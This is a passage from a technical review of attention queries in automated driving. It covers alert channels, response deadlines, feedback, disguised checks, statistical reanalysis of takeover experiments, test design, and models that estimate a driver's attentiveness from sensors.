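A correct yes-or-no answer is therefore weak evidence that the driver is paying attention, but a wrong answer is fairly strong evidence that they aren't. Four options are a reasonable compromise on a screen, since a longer list takes more time to read. An open question, such as asking the driver to name an object aloud, makes guessing even harder. These figures assume that the wrong answers are plausible. If most junctions in the area have stop signs, "stop sign" is a good guess no matter how many options the car offers.

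### Sight, sound, vibration or smell

A supervisor who is looking elsewhere may miss a prompt that appears only on a screen. *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2015) describes three test-track experiments on this and related questions, funded by the US road-safety agency NHTSA. In the first, 25 people rode in a Level 2 car for 90 minutes while doing tasks on a tablet, and the car repeatedly alerted them to take control. They took 4.8 seconds on average with a light alone and 1.3 seconds when the seat vibrated as well. They were also faster with a red light, at 2.9 seconds on average, than with a yellow one, at 6.3 seconds, which some people missed altogether.

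Other experiments find much smaller differences. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers and list the average times that Yoon and colleagues (2019) recorded for urgent takeover requests:

| Channel | During a phone conversation | While watching a video |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | 2.56 s | 2.42 s |
| Vibration | 2.49 s | 2.18 s |
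| Sound | 2.32 s | 2.23 s |
| Sight and vibration | 2.15 s | 1.88 s |
| Sight and sound | 2.11 s | 1.97 s |
| Vibration and sound | 2.18 s | 2.05 s |
| All three | 2.22 s | 1.95 s |

People responded faster to any two channels than to one, and adding a third brought no consistent gain. The differences were small compared with the variation between people, which was around one second. The effect on the test track was probably large because someone working on a tablet can easily overlook a small light. A designer should use a second channel mainly to make sure the person notices the prompt, and should not expect it to speed up someone who would have noticed anyway.

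Where a visual prompt appears also matters. In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) propose that a car should adapt its takeover requests to the situation. They ran two simulator studies. The first, with 29 people, compared a display in the driver's line of sight with a tablet beside the steering wheel. The second, with 37 people, varied the time allowed. Participants typed text or searched for items on a screen while the car drove through rural and urban areas.

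Gomaa and colleagues recommend the display in the line of sight and a longer deadline for events without danger in complex surroundings, and the lower display and a shorter deadline for dangerous events in simple surroundings. The first recommendation is the closer match for an attention query, which involves no danger, but they studied only requests for the driver to take over. They also warn that a driver engrossed in a phone may not respond to a warning on the windscreen.

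Smell has been suggested as a gentler way to rouse a drowsy driver. In their 2026 experiment, Wang and colleagues released a peppermint scent either with a beep or three seconds before it, and compared both with the beep alone. Technical problems left only 33 of the 54 trials usable. Participants reported noticing the scent in 8 of 13 trials when it was released with the beep, but in only 2 of 8 when it was released earlier. The results can't show which timing is best, because an experimenter sprayed the scent by hand, nobody measured when it reached the driver, and the traffic scenarios differed between conditions.

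The study by Wang and colleagues shows why smell is a poor channel for a query. In a pilot test, people noticed the scent about three seconds after the spray, longer than many drivers take to respond to a takeover request. The scent also lingers, so the researchers left at least five minutes after each scented drive for it to clear. Their design used the beep to signal the request and the scent to supplement it.

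Vibration has a similar limitation, since it can alert a driver but can't convey a question about what is on the road. It makes sense to get the driver's attention with a short tone or a pulse in the seat, then ask the question in speech. A written question makes the driver look at the screen before the road. In a control room, where people are already listening to radio traffic, text next to the main display may work better.

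### How long the question stays open

The time allowed for an answer affects what a query tests. The Delft participants had 30 seconds, enough to search the radar screen for an answer they didn't know, which suited the aim of making them look. But 30 seconds is too long to test whether a supervisor was already following the situation, because someone who had been reading a magazine could still find the answer in time.

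Liang and colleagues conclude that drivers respond better to takeover requests when they have more time than they need, but worse again when the deadline is unnecessarily long. Drivers overreact when they have too little time and may treat the request as a false alarm when they have too much. Takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds across the reviewed experiments, but study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers are far slower than average, so a deadline based on the average would be too short for many of them. Liang and colleagues suggest predicting how long each driver will need in the current situation and adding a margin.

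Showing the time remaining can slow people down. In the third test-track experiment, 25 people sat in a car that simulated Level 3 driving. When an urgent alert told them to switch off the automation at once and the car began to brake, they took control in 2.3 seconds on average if nothing was in the way. They took 17.0 seconds with a staged alert, which began with a message to prepare for manual control and a countdown. Blanco and colleagues think the drivers were following the instructions, and that people who know they have time may use it to finish what they are doing. The two alerts differed in several ways, so the countdown may not be the main cause.

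The most useful time limit for an attention query is the time the supervisor would have in a real handoff. If a car typically gives eight seconds' notice, an answer after 20 seconds should count as late even if it is correct. The car can leave the question on the screen for longer, so that a slow driver still looks at the road, but it should record the response time without showing a countdown. It should also record missing answers separately from wrong ones, because a person who has misread the traffic needs different help from one who has left the desk. The Delft tally combined the two.

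### Telling people whether they were right

Feedback on answers could help keep supervisors alert and correct their understanding of the situation. Mackworth found that telling people how they were doing reduced the vigilance decrement, and Kim and colleagues showed participants a running score to motivate them. They add that the score may have corrected participants' understanding of the traffic, even after a guess. This works with yes-or-no questions because a person who learns that their answer was wrong knows the other one is right. With four options, the system also has to give the correct answer.

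It can do so only if it has the correct answer. Attention queries have an advantage over handoff requests, since the system asks about things it has already identified with high confidence. But high-confidence identifications are sometimes wrong, and the system should not tell a driver who correctly reports a yield sign that it was a stop sign. When a normally reliable driver's answer differs from the car's, a neutral reply is safer, and the car should check again or slow down.

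Each feedback message gives the supervisor one more thing to read or hear. A brief tone for a correct answer and a spoken correction for a wrong one would keep this burden small. No study has compared attention queries with and without feedback, so this advice rests on Mackworth's result and common sense.

### Whether a check looks like a real request

In the Berkeley design, an attention query looks exactly like a real request for help. The Delft questions were easy to tell from real failures because they appeared in their own window, while a real failure set off an alarm. A disguised check measures how people respond when they think the answer matters. People who know a question is only a check can give it less effort, or ignore it when they are busy. But disguise can make people trust the system less, and every harmless check may make the next real request seem less important.

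The second test-track experiment gives some idea of what happens when people can't tell an attention reminder from a real alert. Fifty-six people spent three one-hour sessions in a Level 2 car, again doing tasks on a tablet. One group received a reminder whenever they had looked away from the road for 2 seconds, another after 7 seconds, and a third never. Each reminder began with a light. If the driver didn't respond within 5 seconds, the seat also vibrated, and after another 5 seconds a sound was added. The reminders were indistinguishable from the alert the car gave when it was really drifting out of its lane, and nobody explained the difference to the participants.

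The 2-second prompts kept drivers' eyes on the road the most over the whole experiment. The 7-second prompts came when drivers had become very inattentive, and attention clearly rose afterward. Drivers in the two groups took an average of 2.4 seconds to respond to a prompt in the first session and 3.0 seconds in later ones. Blanco and colleagues suggest that responses slowed because the prompts did not signal a problem that needed correcting. They also caution that drivers may have looked up partly to find out why the car had alerted them.

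In one session the experimenters made the car drift out of its lane with no alert, and stopped the prompts while it did so. Vasquez (2015), in *The Effects of a Driver Monitoring System on Drivers’ Trust, Satisfaction*, a thesis on the same 56 drivers, gives the results:

| | Prompt after 2 s | Prompt after 7 s | No prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per hour | 223 | 64 | 0 |
| Looked up during the drift | 44% | 80% | 41% |
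| Took the wheel | 44% | 70% | 35% |
| Car left the lane | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Trust in the system (1 to 7) | 5.3 | 5.5 | 6.3 |

The drivers with 7-second prompts were about twice as likely to look up as those with none. Vasquez's figure of more than five times compares odds rather than probabilities, and its margin of error runs from 1.3 to 25. The differences in taking the wheel and in leaving the lane were not statistically significant. The 7-second group's advantage over the 2-second group wasn't significant either, so the experiment doesn't establish that fewer prompts work better.

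Still, the 2-second group watched the road most, yet did little better than people who received no prompts. Vasquez suggests that they may have come to rely on the prompts to tell them when to look, or that habituation had set in. If they were relying on the prompts, the drift was the worst case for them, because the prompts had stopped.

The lower trust in both prompted groups is harder to interpret because about 44% of the prompts were false: they came when the driver was already watching or continued after the driver had looked up. One driver complained, "I would look up and nothing was happening." A disguised attention query will often produce the same experience, even when the sensors work perfectly.

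None of these experiments compared marked and disguised checks. A reasonable compromise is to tell supervisors at the outset that some questions will be checks, to make those questions look and sound like real ones, and to identify each check once it has been answered. Supervisors then have a reason to take every question seriously and are not left with a false idea of the system's abilities. Only questions should be disguised this way. A car should never imitate a demand to take over immediately, because a driver who grabs the wheel or brakes hard for no reason may cause an accident.

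### Rewriting a bad prompt

Suppose a car is approaching a junction with a stop sign, and a van is coming from the right. The screen shows the message "Stop sign ahead. Are you paying attention? Press OK."

A simple test is whether the driver could answer without looking at the road. Here they could, since the message identifies the sign and there is only one button. Changing it to "Is there a stop sign ahead?" barely helps, because in this area the answer is nearly always yes.

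A better prompt starts with a pulse in the seat, and then a voice asks, "What is the vehicle on the road to the right doing?" The driver can answer that it is waiting, that it is moving towards the junction, or that there is no vehicle. Without the last option, the question would reveal that a vehicle is there. The driver has to look to answer without guessing, and so learns about the vehicle, which they would need to know about if they had to take over.

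The car should ask about the van early enough for the driver to answer before the junction, and only if its sensors have identified the van with confidence. It records whether the driver answered within the time a real handoff would allow. Then it says, "Correct. That was a check."

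## Testing whether a query improves the next response

Even a well-worded query is only a nuisance if it doesn't improve the next response, so a designer should check that queries work before building a planner to decide when to ask them. The most direct evidence is the web experiment by Pant and colleagues, in which a query made distracted people slightly faster at answering a real request 10 seconds later but had no measurable effect on how often they were right.

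### The Berkeley game

Pant and colleagues ran the experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, because the pandemic ruled out laboratory work. About 40 of the 56 participants produced usable data. Losing more than a quarter of the participants is especially concerning in a study of attention, because those lost may include the people who stopped paying attention.

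Each person played a ten-minute game, watching from above as a car they could not steer drove itself along a straight one-way road. A new object appeared every 10 seconds. For some objects, the screen showed the question "What is the boxed item?", and the player had 4 seconds to press the right key, using an on-screen legend. In alternating 150-second blocks, players also had a distractor task of solving arithmetic problems such as 67 − 59, with 5 seconds for each.

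The objects came in sets of three, and the third always brought a handoff request. For each set, the game chose at random between three options with equal odds:

- an attention query about the second object, 10 seconds before the handoff request
- an attention query about the first object, 20 seconds before it
- no attention query

Everyone experienced all three options, both with and without the arithmetic.

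| Comparison | Without | With | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: response time | 1,807 ms | 2,171 ms | Yes |
| Arithmetic: correct answers | 96.6% | 89.4% | Yes |
| Query 10 s earlier, distracted periods | 2,172 ms | 2,018 ms | Yes |
| Query 10 s earlier, all periods | 1,926 ms | 1,937 ms | No |
| Query 20 s earlier, all periods | 1,922 ms | 2,001 ms | No |

The arithmetic clearly distracted people and slowed their responses. A query 10 seconds before the handoff request made them 154 ms (7%) faster, which offset about two-fifths of that delay. A car at motorway speed covers about five metres in 154 ms. Pant and colleagues note that Aschersleben and Müsseler (2008) found an improvement of similar size when they showed visual cues to distracted drivers.

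A query 20 seconds before the request had no significant effect, even on distracted people. Neither kind of query changed the proportion of correct answers.

### How strong the evidence is

The main comparison holds up fairly well. Pant and colleagues compared each distracted person's average response time with and without a recent query. The result (t = 3.24) has a p-value of roughly 0.002, so if queries did nothing, a difference this large would appear in about two experiments in a thousand. They ran four tests on the effect of queries, and this result remains significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. But the margin of error is wide, and the same figures imply a true average gain between about 60 and 250 ms.

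The two versions of the paper disagree about the size of the effect. Both use Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. In the conference version, Pant and colleagues give a d of 0.67 and call it large. In the technical report they give 0.27 and call it small. The averages and standard deviations in the technical report settle the matter:

d = (2,172 − 2,018) / √[(533² + 555²) / 2] = 154 / 544 ≈ 0.28

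The smaller figure, 0.28, is right. Another common method, dividing by the spread of the individual gains, gives about 0.51, so a different formula does not explain the 0.67 either. The technical report gives 0.67 for the effect of distraction on accuracy, and someone probably copied that number into the wrong place. A researcher who relied on 0.67 to plan a follow-up comparing two separate groups would recruit about 35 people per group, when an effect of 0.28 requires about 200.

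The wider analysis is less convincing. Pant and colleagues also tested whether the timing of queries affected response times overall, and whether that effect depended on the arithmetic. The overall effect had a p-value of 0.03. The second test matters more, because the argument for queries is that they help distracted people in particular, but its p-value was 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

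Both p-values appear too low. The data violated one of the test's assumptions, so Pant and colleagues applied a standard correction, but the printed values match the uncorrected test. With the correction, the p-values are about 0.08 for the dependence on arithmetic and 0.06 for the overall effect. The technical report also lists a large effect size for query timing and a small one for distraction, the reverse of what its other results imply.

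Distracted people responded 154 ms faster after a query, yet the averages for all periods combined are almost the same with and without one. One possible explanation is that undistracted people were slower after a query, by roughly 175 ms if both kinds of period counted equally. An uneven mix of periods could also produce this pattern, and Pant and colleagues found no significant effect on undistracted people. Still, a query might slow an attentive driver as much as it speeds up a distracted one.

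The accuracy result is mostly uninformative. A ten-minute game contained 20 handoff requests, 10 of them during arithmetic, so each person answered only three or four in each condition while distracted. Across 40 people, that is about 130 answers per condition, enough to reliably detect only an improvement of about 10 percentage points or more, from 89.4% to almost 100%. Pant and colleagues suggest instead that accuracy did not improve because the game could issue a query only once every 10 seconds. Both explanations could be true, and the data can't distinguish between them.

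### How long a query's effect lasts

In the Berkeley experiment, the effect of a query quite possibly declined between 10 and 20 seconds without disappearing. If the gain had halved to 77 ms by 20 seconds, an experiment of this size would have detected the remaining gain only about one time in three. Pant and colleagues also did not test the two delays against each other.

Even the players who got no query had answered a question 30 seconds earlier, because every third object brought a real request. The experiment therefore compares people who last answered a question 10, 20 or 30 seconds ago. It can't show how a query affects a driver who has been reading for 20 minutes, which is the case that matters most for a Level 3 car.

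Some of the gain may have causes other than attention to the road. Attention queries used the same keys and legend as real requests, so answering one gave people practice at the response they were about to need. Every query in the game was also followed by a real request within 20 seconds, so people could not learn, as they would in a real car, that most queries are not followed by one.

*An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that repeated prompts have a longer-lasting effect. In the study, 215 people watched short documentaries, projected over the road ahead, during a 14-minute simulated automated drive. For one group, the message "check environment" replaced the picture whenever the traffic became difficult, while the sound continued. This group did not have to answer anything.

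The interrupted group looked at the video for 376 seconds on average, compared with 473 seconds for people who had no interruptions. Part of the difference arose because there was no video to watch during an interruption. But the interrupted group also looked at the video less during the easier stretches, when it was playing for everyone. Another group's only help was a set of coloured bars beside the video that showed how uncertain the car was. This group looked at the video for 512 seconds, which was not significantly different from the time for people with no help.

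People may have kept checking the road because they expected another interruption. If so, the effect comes from the whole series of prompts, and an experiment that measures only the seconds after each prompt will miss it. However, Gerber and colleagues also asked participants to press a button whenever they spotted certain roadside signs, and to treat this as more important than the film, which gave them a reason to look up that a real passenger doesn't have. The results also concern only where people looked.

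### Alerts for people who are already attentive

If queries mainly help distracted people, their value depends on who is supervising. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tested alerts in a task long and uneventful enough to bore people in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (2012). Nine students aged 18 to 24 supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles in the same kind of mission Hart had used. Each completed two four-hour sessions on different days, one with alerts and one without, in an order that varied between people. They could use books, laptops and phones throughout.

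The alert was a set of doorbell-like chimes played through headphones, and it required no response. The number of alerts rose and fell in a regular cycle that the researchers had fixed in advance. They wanted to encourage people to switch their attention back and forth, as one of the best performers in Hart's experiment had done unprompted.

The alerts made no significant difference to how people divided their attention, how busy they were or how well they scored, though scores were slightly lower with alerts. This is probably because these students hardly needed help. They gave the task their full attention 64% of the time and were distracted only 12% of the time, compared with 34% and 44% in Hart's experiment. On a boredom-proneness questionnaire, they averaged 7.8 out of 28, below the typical American score of about 10.5. Some said the chimes confused them because they were already working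 and could not see why the system was alerting them.

Unlike the others, one participant gave the task his full attention for only 40% of the session with alerts and was distracted for 31% of it. He was also the only one whose attention rose and fell with the number of alerts. Mkrtchyan and colleagues conclude that alerts can help people who are distracted much of the time, but may not suit those who can stay focused on the task.

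This is plausible and agrees with the Berkeley results, but it rests on one man, and testing nine people separately at the usual threshold gives a 37% chance of at least one false positive. His score was lower with the alerts than without them, though the session with alerts was his first, so inexperience could have held his score down. Mkrtchyan and colleagues count it in favour of the alerts that he scored above the group's average with them and below it without them.

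The experiment shows two problems that a better test has to avoid. A prompt can do little for people who are already attentive, so Mkrtchyan and colleagues recommend selecting participants who have trouble sustaining attention. People's attention also changes between sessions. In the second session the students gave the task their full attention only 58% of the time, and several said they had learned that it needed little watching. If everyone had done the session with alerts second, the alerts would have seemed to make people less attentive.

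### Designing a better test

Pant and colleagues planned a second experiment, online, in which a planning model would choose when to send a query, and then a virtual-reality study in the laboratory. They do not appear to have published either, so a designer who wants to rely on attention queries will probably have to run a new test.

**Decide how large a gain would be worth having.** This determines the number of people. For two separate groups, a common rule of thumb is

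people per group ≈ 16 × (spread between people / smallest gain worth detecting)²

which gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size.

| Response | Spread between people | Gain to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 544 ms | 154 ms | 200 |
| Taking over the car | 1,000 ms | 154 ms | 675 |
| Taking over the car | 1,000 ms | 500 ms | 64 |

The first row uses the Berkeley figures, and the other two use the spread of about one second found in research on takeovers. Few laboratories can put 675 people through a driving simulator, so a sensible approach is to look for small effects online, where recruiting is cheap, and then use the simulator to check whether the gain in a full takeover is large enough to matter.

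The test should include a group that gets no prompts, because that is the only way to learn how people respond without them. Blanco and colleagues included such a group in their test-track experiment on attention reminders. A third group should hear a plain tone whenever the second group gets a question. If the tone works as well as the question, the benefit comes from the interruption and has little to do with the question's content. Some questions should also require a different kind of answer than the real request does, to rule out practice with the keys as the explanation.

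Using separate groups takes more people than having everyone try every condition, but it avoids the change between sessions that Mkrtchyan and colleagues found. It also prevents habits learned with prompts from carrying over into the session without them.

Real handoffs should be rare and hard to predict, and most queries should not be followed by one. The Berkeley game had a handoff every 30 seconds. Three in a two-hour session would be 80 times rarer, but still far more than a driver would meet in a reliable car. The researchers should therefore report the first handoff separately, because it is the only one people face without experience of an earlier one.

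*Beyond mere take-over requests* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) offers a useful model for timing. In a simulator, 41 drivers approached zebra crossings under two conditions. In one, the car prompted them to monitor the road 12 seconds before the crossing, then issued a takeover request 7 seconds later if pedestrians were crossing. In the other, they received only the takeover request. In both conditions, the takeover request came 5 seconds before a collision would have happened, so the earlier prompt gave drivers more time to prepare but no more time to respond to the takeover request. Sometimes no takeover request followed the monitoring prompt, just as most attention queries would not lead to an intervention.

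**Vary the delay between the query and the handoff.** Two delays are too few to show how quickly an effect fades. A better set would be 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 seconds, assigned at random. The group without prompts should have its handoffs at the same points in the drive. Instead of testing each delay separately, the researchers can then fit one curve to all of them, such as

gain after t seconds = G × 2^(−t/h)

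where G is the gain immediately after the query and h is the time it takes to halve. As an invented example, take a half-life of 10 seconds and a gain of 154 ms at 10 seconds. The gain would be 77 ms at 20 seconds, 19 ms at 40 and about 1 ms at 80. A planner needs this curve much more than it needs to know whether the effect at 20 seconds is statistically significant.

Sessions should be long enough for people to tire. Ten minutes is too short, because attention in most vigilance tasks is still falling at that point. A two-hour session with no handoffs in the first half-hour would test people after most of the usual decline. Participants should have their own phones with them, because a conversation with a friend is harder to put down than arithmetic problems set by an experimenter.

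The researchers also need to know whether queries slow down people who are already watching. To find out, they can assign some people to supervise without any distraction and plan, before the experiment, to compare how queries affect the two groups. A preliminary session without queries would show whose attention tends to drift. The researchers should use that session to choose participants before assigning them to groups, because picking out the most distracted person afterwards would repeat the problem with the single drone operator.

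A test should measure accuracy as well as speed, because people can answer faster by thinking less, and a gain in speed alone may be worthless. The most useful single measure is the share of real requests that people answer correctly before the deadline. It counts missing answers as failures, whereas an average response time has to leave them out, which can make a group that often fails to respond look faster than it is.

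When people are already good at the task, researchers need many answers to detect an improvement in accuracy. Detecting a rise from 89.4% to 92.4% takes about 1,400 answers per condition, or roughly 470 people with three requests each. Researchers can reduce this number by making the requests harder. If people without prompts get 70% right, about 290 answers per condition are enough to detect a rise to 80%. In the simulator, researchers should also record how well people drive after taking over.

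The test should also measure how much the queries disrupt what people are doing. If people answer road questions faster but stop making progress with their film or work, the queries have only moved their attention to the road. That is the aim for a Level 2 driver, but it removes much of a Level 3 driver's reason for buying the car.

At the end of the session, participants should also say whether they would keep the queries switched on. In the survey by Pant and colleagues, 49 of the 56 people wanted the car to involve them when it was uncertain, and almost as many, 45, favoured non-critical questions. The respondents may not have thought much about the difference between questions the car needs answered and questions it doesn't, but participants would see it clearly after two hours of answering the second kind.

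The designer should decide in advance what each result would mean for the product. If people do no better after a question than after a tone, the car should use the tone, which is quicker and demands less. If the gain disappears within 20 seconds, queries are worth asking only when the car can predict a handoff that far ahead, so the designer should work on prediction before the planner. If queries help distracted people and slow down attentive ones, the car must be able to tell the two apart before it asks.

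## Estimating how attentive the supervisor is now

Whether a query helps depends on what the supervisor is doing at that moment, which the system can only infer. Cameras and body sensors can show where a person is looking or how drowsy they are, but not whether they have understood the situation. A model that works well for one driver may fail for another.

### What a system can observe

*Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving* (Wu, Nartey and colleagues, 2026) reviews 85 studies and groups the sensing methods into cameras, sensors on the body, and measurements of the vehicle's motion. Vehicle measurements such as steering angle can reveal a drowsy driver in an ordinary car, but they provide little information about the driver while the car steers itself. The supervisor's answer to an attention query is another source of information.

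| Signal | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze and head position | Where the person is looking | Whether they understand what they see |
| Eyelids and blinking | Drowsiness | A wide-awake person thinking about something else |
| Hands on the wheel | That the person can reach the controls | Whether they are watching the road |
| Heart rate and skin response (sweating) | Stress, effort or excitement | The cause, which may be a film |
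| Speed and correctness of an answer | Whether the person could find out one fact in time | Everything the question didn't cover |

Liang and colleagues reviewed takeover research and found consistent evidence that physical readiness and visual attention predict takeover time. A camera aimed at the driver's face and hands can record both, so it is the sensible place to start.

Published accuracy figures for these sensors require careful interpretation. Only 12 of the 85 studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed dealt directly with Level 3 driving, and 49 used stand-in tasks. The studies also defined the driver's state too differently for the reviewers to pool the results.

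### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

*Temporal Dashboard Gaze Variance (TDGV) Changes for Measuring Cognitive Distraction While Driving* explains that researchers distinguish visual distraction, when drivers look away from the road, from cognitive distraction, when they are thinking about something else. A camera detects visual distraction far more easily. *Talking-associated cognitive loads degrade the quality of gaze behavior* reports that talking on the phone delays drivers' responses to their surroundings, even when the phone is hands-free. A driver on a hands-free call may still be looking at the road and holding the wheel with both hands.

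Mind wandering has even fewer visible signs. *Detecting and Quantifying Mind Wandering during Simulated Driving* suggests that it may cause crashes in which nothing visible distracted the driver, and notes that it is more likely on familiar routes. People can also look at a scene and miss much of what is in it. *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* describes a classic experiment in which people counted the passes between basketball players in a video. They counted accurately, but most didn't notice a woman with an umbrella walking across the court.

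*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. After 30 minutes of highly reliable automated driving, the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers still crashed while looking at the object. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent the crashes. The paper concludes that these drivers had not understood that they needed to act.

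A gaze tracker and a steering sensor would have rated all 21 as ready. An attention query asking them to name the object would probably have given the same result. Asking what the car would do next would have been more likely to reveal the misunderstanding.

### How well models predict a takeover

In *DeepTake* (2020), Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether a driver would respond to a takeover request, how quickly, and how well they would then steer. Twenty people aged 18 to 30 used a simple driving simulator, and the analysis covers 17 of them. Each went through 45 takeover events while talking, using a phone, reading or doing arithmetic. The network's inputs were a questionnaire and data from eye-tracking glasses, pulse and skin sensors, and the car in the 10 seconds before each event.

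Its accuracy was 96% in predicting whether drivers would respond, 93% for takeover time and 83% for takeover quality. Earlier models of takeover time or quality were 61% to 79% accurate. But the network reached 93% by sorting takeover times into just three classes: under 2.6 seconds, 2.6 to 6.1 seconds, and longer. The middle class spans 3.5 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h covers almost 100 metres. With five narrower classes, accuracy dropped to 77%. Pakdamanian and colleagues caution that they had no data from real roads and ran the network only on recorded data.

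Prediction still looks difficult in more recent studies. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) predicted takeover time in seconds, using 466 takeovers by 57 drivers in a simulator. The average error was 1.01 seconds when the predictions used only the drivers' characteristics, such as age, experience and driving style. Adding measures of situation awareness and spare capacity (the driver's ability minus the demands of the task) reduced it to 0.88 seconds, which is still about a third of the average takeover time across the field.

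A real car would probably do worse because it would have to decide before much of this information existed. Drivers rated their own awareness and capacity after each takeover, and the eye-tracking data continued until they had changed lanes. The study also found that situation awareness mainly helped to predict how soon drivers looked up and pressed the takeover button, while spare capacity better predicted how soon they deliberately took control. A query that improves awareness may therefore make drivers look up sooner without doing much for the rest of the takeover.

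In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a score from pupil size and eye movements in the five seconds before a takeover request. A model that included this score classified 81.8% of reaction times correctly. But the study had only 108 trials from 27 people, and the final test used about 22 of them. The model got 18 right, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 60% to 95%. The researchers also split the trials at random, so the same person could appear in both training and testing. Whether drivers had been working or watching entertainment changed their eye movements but had no significant effect on their reaction times.

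*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) points out that most of these models also do not adapt once trained, so they may fail with an unusual driver or in the first three seconds after a handover, when the driver's state is changing quickly.

### When the situation matters more than the body

The same driver may be ready for one kind of handoff and not for another. In *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), 38 people took over a simulated car when either a pedestrian walked into the road and stopped or a crashed vehicle blocked a lane. Beforehand, they had no other task, held a conversation or did a memory exercise.

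With no other task, dealing with the pedestrian took about 15 seconds on average, and dealing with the crashed vehicle took about 6.5 seconds less. Neither the conversation nor the memory exercise had a significant effect on these times.

The bodily signals were hard to interpret. People usually sweat more under mental load, but in the pedestrian scenario the wristband recorded about five skin responses with no task, three during conversation and two during the memory exercise. Azimi and colleagues suggest that waiting for something to go wrong is itself a strain, or that people neglected the extra task to watch the road. But the number of responses per minute did not differ significantly, so differences in recording length may also have contributed.

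Heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, did not differ reliably either. It averaged about 195 milliseconds with no task, compared with 25 to 43 milliseconds on the same measure in the DeepTake data. Missed beats inflate this figure, so the wristband readings may have been too noisy to show a difference.

The experiment doesn't show that bodily signals are useless. It timed drivers from their first use of the controls until the hazard was cleared, so it didn't measure how quickly they reacted, and a pedestrian may take longer to deal with than a stationary car. But a designer should include the road ahead in any estimate of readiness, because a driver's pulse doesn't indicate what kind of hazard will come next.

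### Differences between people

*Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model of one driver works for another. Four men drove a Level 2 car on public highways while wearing a wristband that recorded pulse, skin response, temperature and movement. A co-pilot staged scenarios that varied where the driver looked, whether his hands were on the wheel and whether he was distracted. The model classified each 30 seconds of data into one of four levels of awareness.

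Models trained and tested on the same man were right 93% of the time on average. Models trained on the other three men were right only 54% of the time, though random guessing would give 25%. They recognised 96% of one man's least aware periods but only 49% of another's.

The 93% is probably too high. A new 30-second window started every 3 seconds, so neighbouring windows shared 90% of their data, and the researchers split the windows at random between training and testing. Many test examples were therefore near-copies of training examples. The 54% doesn't have this problem, so it better indicates how such a wristband would perform on a new owner's first day.

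Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues suggest starting with a general model for each driver and adapting it as data accumulate. This may not be enough, because people also change during a session. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025) reports fitting a model to the first half of each person's session and testing it on the second half. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 100% across seven people, all of whom the model had fitted well over the full session.

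### False readings

A rule for detecting distraction can seem reasonable and still fail. In the experiment that *Adaptive automation* describes, software measured how long drivers looked away from the road and was meant to switch the automation on when they were distracted. Some drivers glanced rapidly between the road and another task, and never looked away long enough for the software to class them as distracted.

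False alarms are likely to outnumber correct ones when inattention is rare. In an invented example, a driver is inattentive 5% of the time, and a detector flags 90% of inattentive moments and 10% of attentive ones. In 1,000 readings, it gives about 45 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings are false. Its overall accuracy is 90%, lower than the 95% it would get by reporting "attentive" every time. Feng recommends examining false predictions of readiness alongside average accuracy, because these errors can lead a car to hand over control to someone who isn't ready.

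The estimate should also be more conservative when the data look unfamiliar. In *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*, Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021) use DeepTake in their alert controller. They plan to lower the estimated attention level when sensor readings fall outside the range in which they have verified the network.

### Turning observations into a belief

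A system can combine these uncertain signals into a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state of the supervisor's attention. If the only states are "attentive" and "inattentive", the probability of "attentive" is enough. Unlike the car that nudged other drivers, the system also has to account for how its own prompts affect the supervisor's attention.

Drougard, Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed-initiative mission planning considering human operator state estimation based on physiological sensors*, give the standard rule for doing this. They proposed using it for a person who operates a firefighting robot, with eye-tracking, heart-rate data and the operator's clicks as the observations. In words, the rule is:

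new belief in a state ∝ (chance of the observation in that state) × (chance of being in that state after the action)

The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to one. The system gets the last term by applying the expected effect of its own action to its old belief.

All the figures in the following example are illustrative. A car starts with a belief of 50% that its driver is inattentive, and it asks a question. Suppose a question makes 60% of inattentive drivers attentive and has no effect on those who already are. Before the driver has responded at all, the belief in "inattentive" falls to:

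0.50 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.20

The car then takes account of what happens in the first time step, which might be one second long.

| In the first time step | Chance if inattentive | Chance if attentive | Belief in "inattentive" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Quick correct answer | 8% | 38% | 5% |
| Quick wrong answer | 2% | 2% | 20% |

For silence, the calculation is:

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 0.27

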